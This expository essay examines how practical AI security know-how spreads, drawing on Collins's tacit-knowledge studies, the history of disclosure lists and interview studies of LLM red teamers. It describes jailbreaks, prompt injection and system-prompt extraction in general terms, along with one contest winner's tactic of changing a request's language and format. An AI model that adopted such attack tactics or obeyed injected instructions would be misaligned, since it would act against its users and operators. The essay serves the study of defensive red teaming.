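# How practical AI security knowledge spreads outside academic papers

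## What tacit knowledge is and why security work depends on it

Practical AI security knowledge is the know-how people use to find, demonstrate and repair weaknesses in AI systems. Practitioners, who test, attack or defend these systems, include salaried security staff, contractors and hobbyists. They publish some of what they know in academic papers. They also pass it on in conversation, at hacker conferences, in chat groups, on livestreams and in contests. Some of it is never put into words. Philosophers and sociologists call this part tacit knowledge, and they were studying it in physics laboratories decades before people began attacking chatbots.

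Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, to help its defenders. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation later used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and the US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in the model, whereas the older exercise questioned the whole plan and the organisation behind it.

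A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system acts against its user or operator. The user may only have asked for a summary of the day's messages.

Someone who finds such a flaw can follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time, often about ninety days in ordinary software. The delay protects users while the vendor works on a fix, and the deadline discourages the vendor from delaying. Findings often appear as grey literature, meaning blog posts, talks, slides and company reports that no journal or academic conference has reviewed. It comes out quickly and can be very detailed,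 but nobody has to check it before publication, and web pages can disappear.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded so that a stranger can use it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but has not put into words, or cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. As Thornton (2013) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Polanyi began from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a friend's face among a million strangers but cannot say how.

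Polanyi also wrote down the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody rides by working this out, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, Polanyi thought that no knowledge can be wholly explicit, because a map or a formula means nothing to a reader who lacks the skill to use it.

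Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied working scientists since the early 1970s, is more interested in how knowledge passes between groups than in what goes on in one person's head. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge by how hard it is to make explicit. Taber's (2013) review of the book, *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, describes the three categories as weak, medium and strong.

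The weak kind is relational. It could be put into words, but it stays unspoken because one person is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other needs to hear. A tester might report a jailbreak accurately but leave out the one sentence needed to explain that it works only late in a long conversation, because all of that tester's conversations are long.

Somatic knowledge, the medium kind, depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. Attacking a chatbot takes little physical skill, so the closest example is trained perception. After thousands of exchanges, a tester may read a refusal and sense at once that the model is close to complying, much as people recognise a face. A machine could perhaps learn to measure the same thing, and Collins accepts that somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit.

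People acquire collective knowledge, the strong kind, only by living in a society, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to spell it out. In security work, they need it to judge whether an attack succeeded. Whether a reply is an insult, a joke between friends or a usable threat depends on who says it to whom, and the conventions change from year to year. A written scoring guide can list examples, but the person applying it still has to understand these conventions.

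### The TEA laser

Collins based this scheme on observations of scientists trying to copy each other's equipment. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Gas lasers gain power as the gas pressure rises, but at high pressure the electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by firing very short pulses across the laser's axis. Origin had a working device early in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

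In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. Two were government laboratories, a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon and another he calls Whitehall, and five were university physics departments. He found them by asking each laboratory to name others, then checked the list against a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country, a set of grant applications and a citation search, and found none he had missed. He also interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

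Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had made it work. The laboratories outside Origin learned to build working lasers through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Collins counted twelve such links. In four of them, someone had gone to work at the source for a time. Six links grew out of earlier exchanges of information and five out of direct or indirect acquaintance. The only one that began with a plain letter of enquiry was shaky at first. One North American link existed because a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man for somebody who worked at the source. Grimbledon was at the centre of the British network. Baird, the Scottish department, got its information from Americans who had taken their doctorates under the same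 supervisor as one of its own members.

The source also had to have built a laser. Two of the people Collins interviewed had tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

Papers were not enough, partly because of rivalry. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article gives enough to prove the work was done but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who received visitors answered their questions but volunteered nothing. This let them appear open while withholding details that visitors didn't know were important enough to ask about.

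The builders did not always suspect it either. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), an interview nearly fifty years later, Collins described a detail that people working from a circuit diagram had missed. The diagram showed a capacitor joined to the top electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so they stood it on the bench. The connecting lead was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too.

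Unnecessary precision did as much damage as missing detail. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked completely. Collins estimated that the laboratories' failure to talk to each other wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

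Collins left open the possibility that someone could build the laser from print alone. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and one American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were right. Collins also admitted that he had picked a favourable case, because the device was new, nobody had learned about it as a student, and its workings were visible on the bench.

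### Sapphire and trust

It was clear when a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make a wall smoke. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a case where outsiders could not tell whether the original result was real. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly it stops ringing after a blow. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals from military work, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up.

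In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Yet after a few days in Moscow the Glasgow physicists believed the result, because they had seen how carefully the Moscow group worked and because of their impression of the people. Checkhov left them a piece of sapphire that he said was good. In three weeks they tried twenty ways of suspending it and got no reading above 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to tell him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

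Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal such a sequence would almost count as disproof, but the Glasgow group carried on. Checkhov came back with another crystal and worked with them for a further week, and in June 1999 they measured a Q of over 10⁸. A member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

They had picked up a set of tricks, among other things. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any friction there drains its energy. Checkhov used a much shorter thread, made of fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow team had used steel piano wire, and greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Russians' own book mentioned pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount. He also halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber, because a rough vacuum was good enough for trial runs. Above all, he was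 patient. The Glasgow team had tended to accept a figure after several runs gave the same result, while Checkhov kept making tiny changes for days before he believed it.

Collins concludes that trust leads to successful repetition at least as much as repetition leads to trust, since only people who believe a result will keep trying to repeat it through a year of failure. The Glasgow physicists had better reasons than personal liking to believe the Russian claim. It broke no physical law, and mistakes in this experiment nearly always lower the reading, because energy leaks out of a crystal easily and hardly ever leaks in. But Collins points out that cheating would have been very easy. If the Moscow figures had been wrong, the Glasgow physicists' trust would have led them to spend just as many months trying to repeat them.

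He proposes that experimenters report how hard the work was, including how many attempts the first success took, over what period, and how many attempts an experienced person still needs. He calls this a second-order measure of skill. It helps someone repeating the work know how long to keep trying before doubting the report.

### Is it tacit or only unwritten?

Much of this may be ordinary information that people forgot, or declined, to write down. One sentence about the length of the lead would have saved several laboratories much trouble. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) makes a general version of this objection. As Kimble explains the argument, observers see a group working without a manual and conclude that its knowledge is tacit. But the group may have absorbed a manual so completely that nobody opens it, or may never have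 needed one because nobody disputed how to proceed. Such knowledge could be written down, and whether anyone does so depends on the costs and benefits. Taber objects on different grounds, arguing that when one person knows something and doesn't tell another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is ignorant. Neither has tacit knowledge, so the relational kind is "an interloper" in Collins's scheme.

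Collins's own evidence gives the objection some support. In 2021 he recalled that the journals had very good information on how to build the laser, but in 1974 he had reported that the early articles did little more than claim priority, and that some scientists thought they would mislead more than help. If the 1974 account is right, some of those failures came from withholding information.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins concedes most of this. He writes that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason" and that a lot of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. But he maintains that until somebody spells such knowledge out, the learner has to get it the same way as the deeper kinds, by spending time with a person who has it. That seems right as an account of how knowledge spreads, but the economists' point still stands, because much of this learning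 in person might be avoidable if somebody spelled the knowledge out.

The distinction matters in security because the two problems have different solutions. Payment, legal protection and editors who insist on details can reduce secrecy. They don't help when the expert doesn't know which detail matters, and then somebody has to watch the expert work. The economists' reasoning also explains why attackers in particular write so little down. Kimble notes that knowledge that is valuable because it is scarce loses that value once it is written down, and an attack on a commercial system may stop working as soon as the vendor reads about it.

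Two philosophical disputes remain open. Turner, in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the idea of collective tacit knowledge and argues that a social account of people's capacity to understand one another would explain as much. Thornton asks whether using short leads counted as knowledge at all, because some builders copied the leads from a working laser without noticing their length, so the detail spread although nobody knew it.

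### How software security learned to share

People in computer security argued for years about what to write down and for whom. From 1989 to 1991, Neil Gorsuch ran Zardoz, a mailing list that described weaknesses in computer systems and where to find them. He approved subscribers one at a time, mostly system administrators, and hackers sought the archives because access was restricted. Scott Chasin started Bugtraq on the opposite principle in November 1993. He thought the official bodies were failing, above all the emergency response centre CERT. His list published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded, a policy that became known as full disclosure. By May 1995, Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers.

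Magazines published longer lessons. In 1996 *Phrack*, an electronic magazine that hackers had produced since 1985, ran an article by Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq and wrote as Aleph One. It explained step by step how an attacker can take control of a program that writes too much data into a small area of memory. Good public explanations had been lacking until then, and the article let a patient outsider learn the technique alone. At conferences such as DEF CON, which began in Las Vegas in 1993, people could also watch a technique at work and question the person who had found it, which print did not allow.

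In *Wearing Many Hats*, a history of the 1990s hacker underground, Goerzen and Coleman argue that publishing flaws openly was one way hackers turned themselves into trusted professionals. In a companion piece, *Anti Security*, they credit hackers with shaming vendors into fixing their products and with helping to develop disclosure rules and the first bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

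The channels were fragile. Full Disclosure opened in July 2002, giving users who thought the Bugtraq list had declined an alternative, and the security company Symantec bought Bugtraq's owner later that year. A closed list where Linux distributors coordinated repairs shut down in 2011 after an intruder compromised it. Bugtraq stopped carrying messages early in 2021 and did not resume until August 2026, under new owners.

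### Why attacks on language models are harder to write down

Levy's article worked because a program handles the same input in nearly the same way every time it runs on the same machine, and a reader who gets a different result can step through the code to find out why. Language models are much less consistent, and it is much harder to trace why their results differ.

Language models' outputs vary from run to run. A model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. If an attack works on 5% of independent attempts, someone who tries it three times has an 86% chance (0.95³) of seeing only refusals, while someone who tries it fifty times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing it work at least once. They can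 contradict each other even though both report honestly. Publishing the number of attempts, as Collins wanted experimenters to do, would explain the disagreement.

The models also change without notice. A company can retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions or add a filter in front of it, and keep the same product name. Some developers offer dated versions that stay fixed until the company retires them, and anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. But most consumer products give researchers nothing fixed to share, as Checkhov could share his crystal by carrying it to Glasgow. A precise account of last spring's attack may describe a system that no longer exists. The ability to find the next attack remains useful, but it is the part a written account is least likely to contain. Kimble similarly argues that manuals in general cost the most to maintain when the activity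 they describe is still changing.

Nobody has a full theory of why a given input works, either. Researchers can offer partial explanations, such as that a model's safety training covered some kinds of text less thoroughly than others, but they cannot use these to reliably predict which of two similar wordings will succeed. One of the TEA laser's developers told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted each other. A tester with a successful jailbreak is in much the same position. Like the builders who copied the short lead without noticing it, the tester passes on the whole input without knowing which parts make it work and which, if any, have no effect.

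In principle, the tester could find out by removing one part at a time. But distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes more than four hundred attempts on each version by the usual statistical standards, and the company may change the model before the tester finishes.

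## What skilled testers know and how they learn it

Testers can get better at finding attacks without being able to say why any of them works. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) tried to find out how by interviewing 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers develop a theory from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. The activity didn't yet have an agreed name. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. At least eighteen other terms came up, including alchemy and spellcasting.

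The researchers began with the people who were most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. They stopped when new interviews added little to their categories. The participants included research scientists, doctoral students, a game designer, an artist, someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm and a penetration tester, whose job is to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. A few belonged to company red teams, and one participant hoped to be hired to attack models. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, though many also worried about what the technology might do.

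The interviews took place over video and lasted just under an hour on average. The interviewers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. The researchers added this exercise after the first interview, when they realised that the conversation went much better with a concrete example. They also hoped that it would bring out tacit knowledge. Testers describing their methods from memory would probably not think to mention how soon they abandon an attempt, or which words in a refusal make them try again, but someone watching the screen can ask about these things. However, thinking aloud brings out only what a person can put into words, and an hour on a video call is much less than the week that Checkhov spent working beside the Glasgow physicists.

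### Five characteristics

Inie and colleagues eventually named the activity LLM red teaming, after the large language models (LLMs) that people were attacking. They gave it five characteristics: testers look for limits, have no malicious intent, work by hand, work as a team, and need what the researchers call an alchemist mindset.

Red teamers look for a model's limits, which separates their work from ordinary use. One participant explained that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want but its creators don't. Participants' most common metaphor for the model was a fortress with walls, guards and back doors. In practice, red teaming and ordinary use overlap, and ordinary tasks also gave people a feel for how a model would respond.

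The researchers found manual work and no malice partly because of whom they chose to study. They looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. They also excluded automated attacks because they wanted to know how humans write prompts. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about criminals or people who attack models mainly by writing software.

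Participants worked together informally, copying each other's attacks, changing them and posting the results. They were careful to give credit. One had written a blog post that collected many examples, and he insisted in the interview that most of them were other people's work.

### The alchemist mindset

Several participants thought of their work as being like alchemy, in which people mixed substances without knowing what was in them or why they reacted. One said it felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Another said he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions" than a toolbox, because people usually know what a tool does. He also thought that joking about spells and demons kept testers honest by reminding them that they didn't understand the models and stopping them from believing their own hype.

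The participants described skill as largely intuition built up through practice. One said that much of it came down to "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Inie and colleagues compare this to reflection-in-action, a term from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think at work. In an unfamiliar case, the practitioner makes a move, watches what happens and revises the plan, so each move both explores the problem and tests a guess about it. Most testers designed an attack while carrying it out. They typically spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on it, and had no clear rule for stopping except that the output was good enough. One described a kind of trance in which he lost an hour or two to something he hadn't meant to try.

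Testers also had to work out what a result meant. When a commercial chatbot appears to disclose its hidden instructions, an outsider can't easily tell whether the text is real or invented. Some participants solved this by setting up a model with hidden instructions they had written themselves, so they would recognise a genuine leak. Another participant described people who regenerate a reply a hundred times, get twelve toxic answers and announce that the model is 12% toxic. That figure applies to a single prompt and gives very little evidence of how the model behaves in general.

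The researchers didn't test whether experienced people's snap judgments were any good. They cite a user study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. People without special training managed it, though those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. So experience seems to help, but in those early years a beginner could do fairly well without it.

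During the two months of interviews, participants saw specific attack techniques stop working from one week to the next. Inie and colleagues found that broader strategies lasted longer. None of the participants doubted that they would keep finding new attacks, and one could not recall a time when he and his colleagues had failed to make a model misbehave.

### A dozen people and very few notes

One participant estimated that the circle had "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter" who were really active. Somebody would post something strange, and the others would adopt it or answer with a variation, which he compared to improvised comedy. Other people followed along on Reddit, on TikTok, and in group chats on Discord and Slack. An invitation-only Slack group for professional red teamers let employees of rival companies compare notes privately, much as Zardoz had done for system administrators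 thirty years earlier.

The professionals depended on the hobbyists too. A member of one company's red team said the team had started with a framework from academic research on attacking machine learning. That framework suited models that output a number. For later systems, which produced text, the team started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

More than half the participants had no orderly way of keeping their prompts or the models' replies. One kept track mostly in his head, with a jumble of documents to help. Another kept some notes on his phone and others in discussion threads on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. One participant, a rare exception, was building a spreadsheet with scores for each model, and hoped to cover a hundred. Many said they ought to be more disciplined. The community had no shared standard for such records, and most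 of what it knew was in screenshots scattered around the internet.

A tester who saves only the successes can't say later how many attempts a success took, which is the figure Collins wanted experimenters to publish. The tester may also forget the failures that shaped an intuition, which makes it even harder to explain to somebody else.

Snowball sampling may have made the group look more closely connected than it was, because people tend to recommend people they know. Collins could check his list of laser builders against outside records, but no register of hobbyist jailbreakers existed. Anyone who attacked models without posting about it was unlikely to be in the sample.

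Few women took part. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. Inie and colleagues suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology, but too many people refused for the sample to show whether that is true. One interviewee joined the researchers partway through to help analyse the transcripts, and the acknowledgements list Jonathan Stray, the paper's second author, among the participants. His inside knowledge probably helped, but it also meant that a member of the community was interpreting the community's accounts.

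The models in the study are long out of use, and many of the attacks that participants demonstrated had stopped working on popular models by the time the final version of the paper appeared. Inie and colleagues point out that later researchers, using other data, arrived at similar classifications of attacks. This is fair support for their classification, but it doesn't show whether people still learn the craft from a few friends online.

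### What became routine

By the middle of the decade, red teaming was a job with meetings and reports. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. Most had jobs at technology companies, and five were university researchers. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) spoke to 22 people who build or reuse the datasets that researchers use to test models. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so their answers are much better evidence of how research made the work more formal than of what the work is like inside a company.

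Neither team watched people attack a model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues accept that observation could have revealed more tacit knowledge, but they wanted people's reasons for their choices, and companies and laboratories rarely let outsiders watch unpublished work. The three studies therefore can't show directly whether the alchemist mindset faded as the work became professional. Their participants also came from different countries and kinds of work, so some differences between the studies may not reflect change over time.

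The clearest change was in how the work was organised. The hobbyists of 2022 had mostly made up their plans as they went along. One company tester, by contrast, told Ren and colleagues that he began the day by reading about new AI systems and possible threats. He then met his team to design tests, set up an environment, ran simulated attacks and wrote a report with suggested improvements for other departments. Colleagues can consult a written report, although it may leave out failed attempts.

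Some testers worked from lists of terms. An outside expert who tested a chatbot for a government received four to five thousand sensitive terms that agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, and had to write prompts to test whether the chatbot would produce them. At a social media company, four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. Such lists let new employees start quickly, and more than half of the people in the study had been red teaming for less than a year. But testers who stick to a list are unlikely to find harms that its compilers didn't think of.

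Researchers had their own version of the list: public datasets of harmful requests. Ten of the 22 people in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reused existing datasets, sometimes because little else was available and sometimes to allow a fair comparison with earlier papers. They usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm too. One participant found that a popular dataset of more than a hundred harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another removed a hundred prompts about copyright from a dataset because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them.

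Nineteen of the 22 studied only single requests, with no conversation after them. Single requests are much easier to store, count and rerun on another model. But much of the skill that the earlier testers described lay in reading a reply and deciding what to try next, and a list of opening requests can't record that skill.

Scoring became partly automatic because there were too many chats for people to read. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million. Researchers often ask another language model to decide whether an attack worked. One participant combined three automatic scorers because he didn't trust any of them alone. The simplest looked for harmful words, and it missed some successful attacks and counted some failed ones as successes. A more sophisticated one could give the same prompt different scores on different runs.

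The company testers were more reluctant to automate. Eleven of the fifteen red teamers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. Still, an automated method could spread the way a trick had spread on Twitter. One tester needed large amounts of false information to test a system, found that ChatGPT could turn one example into many, and told his teammates, who all adopted the method.

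### What companies lose

Paid work was not always easier to learn from. Eleven participants in the study by Ren and colleagues said that red teaming started only after developers had built the product, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found it could reach the internal systems of a weather-prediction product and pause its sensors. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and managers ordered the testers to stop. In cases like these, a team may learn something important about a system but have good reason not to pursue it or write it down.

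The people who had learned the most about a system often had little standing in the organisation. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. When interns leave, the organisation loses whatever they haven't written down. Some people also leave because of the work itself. At one company, men who found it distressing to review AI-generated pornography quit or moved to other tasks, and managers gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to leave.

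Sharing an office with the developers also had a disadvantage. A participant told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in that training, which is where the defenders expect them to look. The expert with the government's list of terms had a manager who told him to use his imagination and avoid any strategy already described online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. Ren and colleagues think this was a mistake, because a known attack may still work.

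### What still rests on judgement

Somebody still has to decide what to test. One dataset builder told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he had focused on illegal activity because he thought it more serious than fake news about celebrities. That was a personal ranking, and anyone who reuses his data will inherit it. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues expected automated tools to adapt to new fields eventually, but only after human experts had supplied the first examples and principles, because until then the tools would have nothing to learn from.

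Testers often found it harder to judge a model's response than to elicit it. Participants in the dataset study described models that began with a refusal and then answered the question anyway. They also struggled to decide whether incorrect instructions for something dangerous should count as harmful. Two were unsure whether printing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song broke copyright law. A researcher working abroad didn't know whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law in his home country was different. Another noted that a polite phrase in English can sound odd in Korean, so a good translation doesn't guarantee a suitable reply.

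These are cases of what Collins calls collective knowledge, which people get from living in a society. A written guide can settle some of them, such as whether to count an answer that follows a refusal, as long as everyone applies the same rule. Others need a specialist. One participant said only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science. Most trusted human judgement more than a model's, but only eight included any human checking in their evaluations, and few had rules for choosing the checkers.

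Academic taste may also keep some of testers' craft from being published. A participant with a background in machine learning said he didn't much like work on rewriting prompts because it contributed little technically. Researchers who share his view have little reason to publish a careful account of how a good tester chooses the next sentence.

### How a newcomer learns

In August 2024 Colin Shea-Blymyer went to DEF CON to learn about red teaming and won a contest there. He was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), so he already knew a good deal about AI, but he had to learn what the contest's organizers were looking for.

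Contestants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, against its model card, which describes what the model does well and badly. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* explains that because the model's output is partly random, contestants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad answers, rather than show a single bad answer.

In his account for CSET, Shea-Blymyer says he started by trying to jailbreak the model, as he would with any new one. After several refusals, he got it to give dangerous information by changing the language and format of the request. The judges told him how to improve his report, and he earned his first reward after adding some statistics. On the second day, the organisers added a harder level, in which contestants had to show a substantial flaw using hundreds of samples. They also began to require English, because the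 judges had struggled to grade answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

Shea-Blymyer didn't understand how a flaw differed from the vulnerabilities that security people usually look for, so he asked one of the organisers, who talked it through with him and pointed him to a blog post and a paper. The explanation was already in print, but he needed someone to tell him that it was what he was missing. He then saw that he had been attacking the model when he should have been attacking the claims in the model card.

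He decided to test the model on legal advice because he remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by relying on ChatGPT for research. First he tried to get the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked, but he had to read every answer closely to make sure it was wrong. He got tired of that and asked about laws that didn't exist instead. Any summary of such a law had to be invented, so he could score the answers with little judgement and without being a lawyer.

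He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. A judge replied that the submission had great potential but needed twenty prompts. He wrote twelve more and won the grand prize for the best single submission, and the model's developers added a warning about professional advice to the model card. He attributed his success to understanding what a flaw was, knowing that language models readily make things up, and having a sense of which mistakes could hurt people. This is only one winner's explanation, and other contestants may have received the same advice without success. But his account records the order in which he learned things, and both times he got stuck, another person helped him continue.

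People who look for flaws in ordinary software, whether they test it for a company before release or attack it from outside afterwards, also learn by practising on real systems, reading about earlier finds and asking more experienced people. But they usually get clearer feedback than AI testers do, because a crash or a leaked file shows at once that something has gone wrong. The same kinds of coding mistake also recur across programs, so people can still learn what to look for from a ten-year-old report, while they usually learn much less from an old jailbreak.

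## Hacker and practitioner conferences

When Shea-Blymyer got stuck at DEF CON, the person who could help him was in the same building. People travel to security conferences largely for this kind of help, since they can watch many of the talks at home later. DEF CON takes place in Las Vegas each August, in the same week as BSidesLV, a cheaper, smaller conference for working professionals, and Black Hat, an expensive one that attracts managers and vendors. DEF CON is the biggest of the three and has dozens of "villages", where volunteers run talks, contests and demonstrations on one subject, such as AI.

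Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) covers 2,295 talks from the three events in 2025 and 2026. Semgrep sells tools that scan code for security flaws, sponsored all three events, and had several employees speak at them. The article recommends pairing AI with the kind of tool Semgrep sells. Its counts are more trustworthy than its advice because anyone can check them against the published programmes.

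Semgrep's staff checked every talk from 2025 and 2026 against the same list of 27 topics, so that changing labels could not create a false trend. For 2025 they also collected transcripts of 556 recorded talks, about 3.2 million words, and used software to count phrases, find demonstrations and score the speakers' tone. For 2026 they had only titles, abstracts and what they saw in person.

AI was already the leading topic in 2025, and its share of talks rose by ten percentage points in 2026. The number of AI talks about attack rose from 23 to 47, while those about defence fell from 19 to 17. Semgrep suggests that this could be a warning to companies. But it sorted the talks by offensive and defensive vocabulary, and most AI talks evidently fell into neither group, since the two groups total only 42 talks for 2025 and DEF CON alone had 105 with AI as a main theme. Speakers competing for a place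 also have a reason to describe an attack in dramatic terms, so the figures may reflect what people propose more than what attackers do.

### Getting on the programme

To present a finding at a conference, practitioners submit a proposal. [un]prompted, a conference for AI security practitioners, first met in San Francisco on 3 and 4 March 2026. Its organisers are volunteers from several older gatherings and from Prompt||GTFO, a series of online demonstrations. Its first call for speakers, [un]prompted (2025), asked for honest accounts of what had worked and what had failed, rather than product pitches, purely theoretical attacks or talks that could have been a blog post. The call closed on 29 January 2026, less than five weeks before the conference opened.

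For a second meeting, planned for 27 to 29 October, [un]prompted (2026) published a scoring system for talk proposals. Applicants had to send an abstract of up to 200 words, a short outline and some evidence, such as code, measurements or attack results. Reviewers scored each proposal without knowing who had sent it. Technical depth and quality of evidence each counted for 40% of the score, and relevance to practitioners and novelty for 10% each. Reviewers broke ties using the speaker's record, including how well they had spoken at earlier conferences. Accepted speakers had to submit their presentation four weeks early and rehearse it in front of committee members.

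Academic peer review also often hides the applicant's name, but academic reviewers usually read the whole paper, while the [un]prompted committee chose from outlines. Academic reviewers can question the method and ask to see the results of another experiment before they accept the paper, and readers then get the text the reviewers approved. A rehearsal may expose a mistake, but it is mainly meant to improve the talk, and nobody on the committee has to repeat the attack.

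In return, practitioners can share their findings much faster, which matters when an attack may stop working within weeks. The low weight on novelty also helps, because academic reviewers often reject careful work when its idea is already known. At [un]prompted, someone who had used a familiar technique in a real company and measured the results could still score 90 out of 100.

Speakers tend to leave their doubts out of proposals because, as Semgrep points out, an abstract is a pitch. In the 2025 transcripts, software that scores tone found speakers at all three events sceptical about AI on average. Such software is crude, but Semgrep's explanation is plausible, and it means that someone who reads only the conference programme will get a more confident account than the audience does.

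### On stage and beside a poster

A good talk can pass on a failure that might never have become a paper, so that listeners with the same problem can avoid repeating it. At BSidesLV in 2025, Mackenzie Jackson said he had tried using a language model to find malicious software packages, and it did worse than traditional scanners. But the scanners raised more false alarms than his team could review, so he ran the scanners first and had the model rate their findings. People then saw only the findings most likely to be real.

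Speakers also supply names for attacks. Semgrep credits the 2025 BSidesLV programme with spreading much of the vocabulary for attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A name lets people search for an attack and ask a colleague whether a product is exposed to it, but it can also make a loose collection of tricks look better understood than it is.

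A demonstration shows things that a speaker would not think to write down, such as the order of the steps and what counts as a promising response. It is weaker as evidence, because the speaker picks an attack that works and has probably practised it, and a single success doesn't show how often the attack works. Some speakers deal with this by building a check into the method. At Black Hat in 2025, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt described AI agents that search for flaws in websites. He required an agent to back up any flaw it reported with a web link that visibly triggered the flaw in an ordinary browser, which a separate program could confirm.

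Conference audiences usually hear a claim before they hear any criticism of it. In its recap of Black Hat 2026, the consultancy Forrester describes a first-day speaker whose recommendations included programming languages that rule out common memory errors. The next day, Yan Shoshitaishvili reported on attempts to rewrite important software libraries in one such language, Rust, and said that the bugs had not disappeared. Forrester jokes that the programme had produced "its own peer review". But anyone who left after the first day, or later watched only the first video, would have missed the correction.

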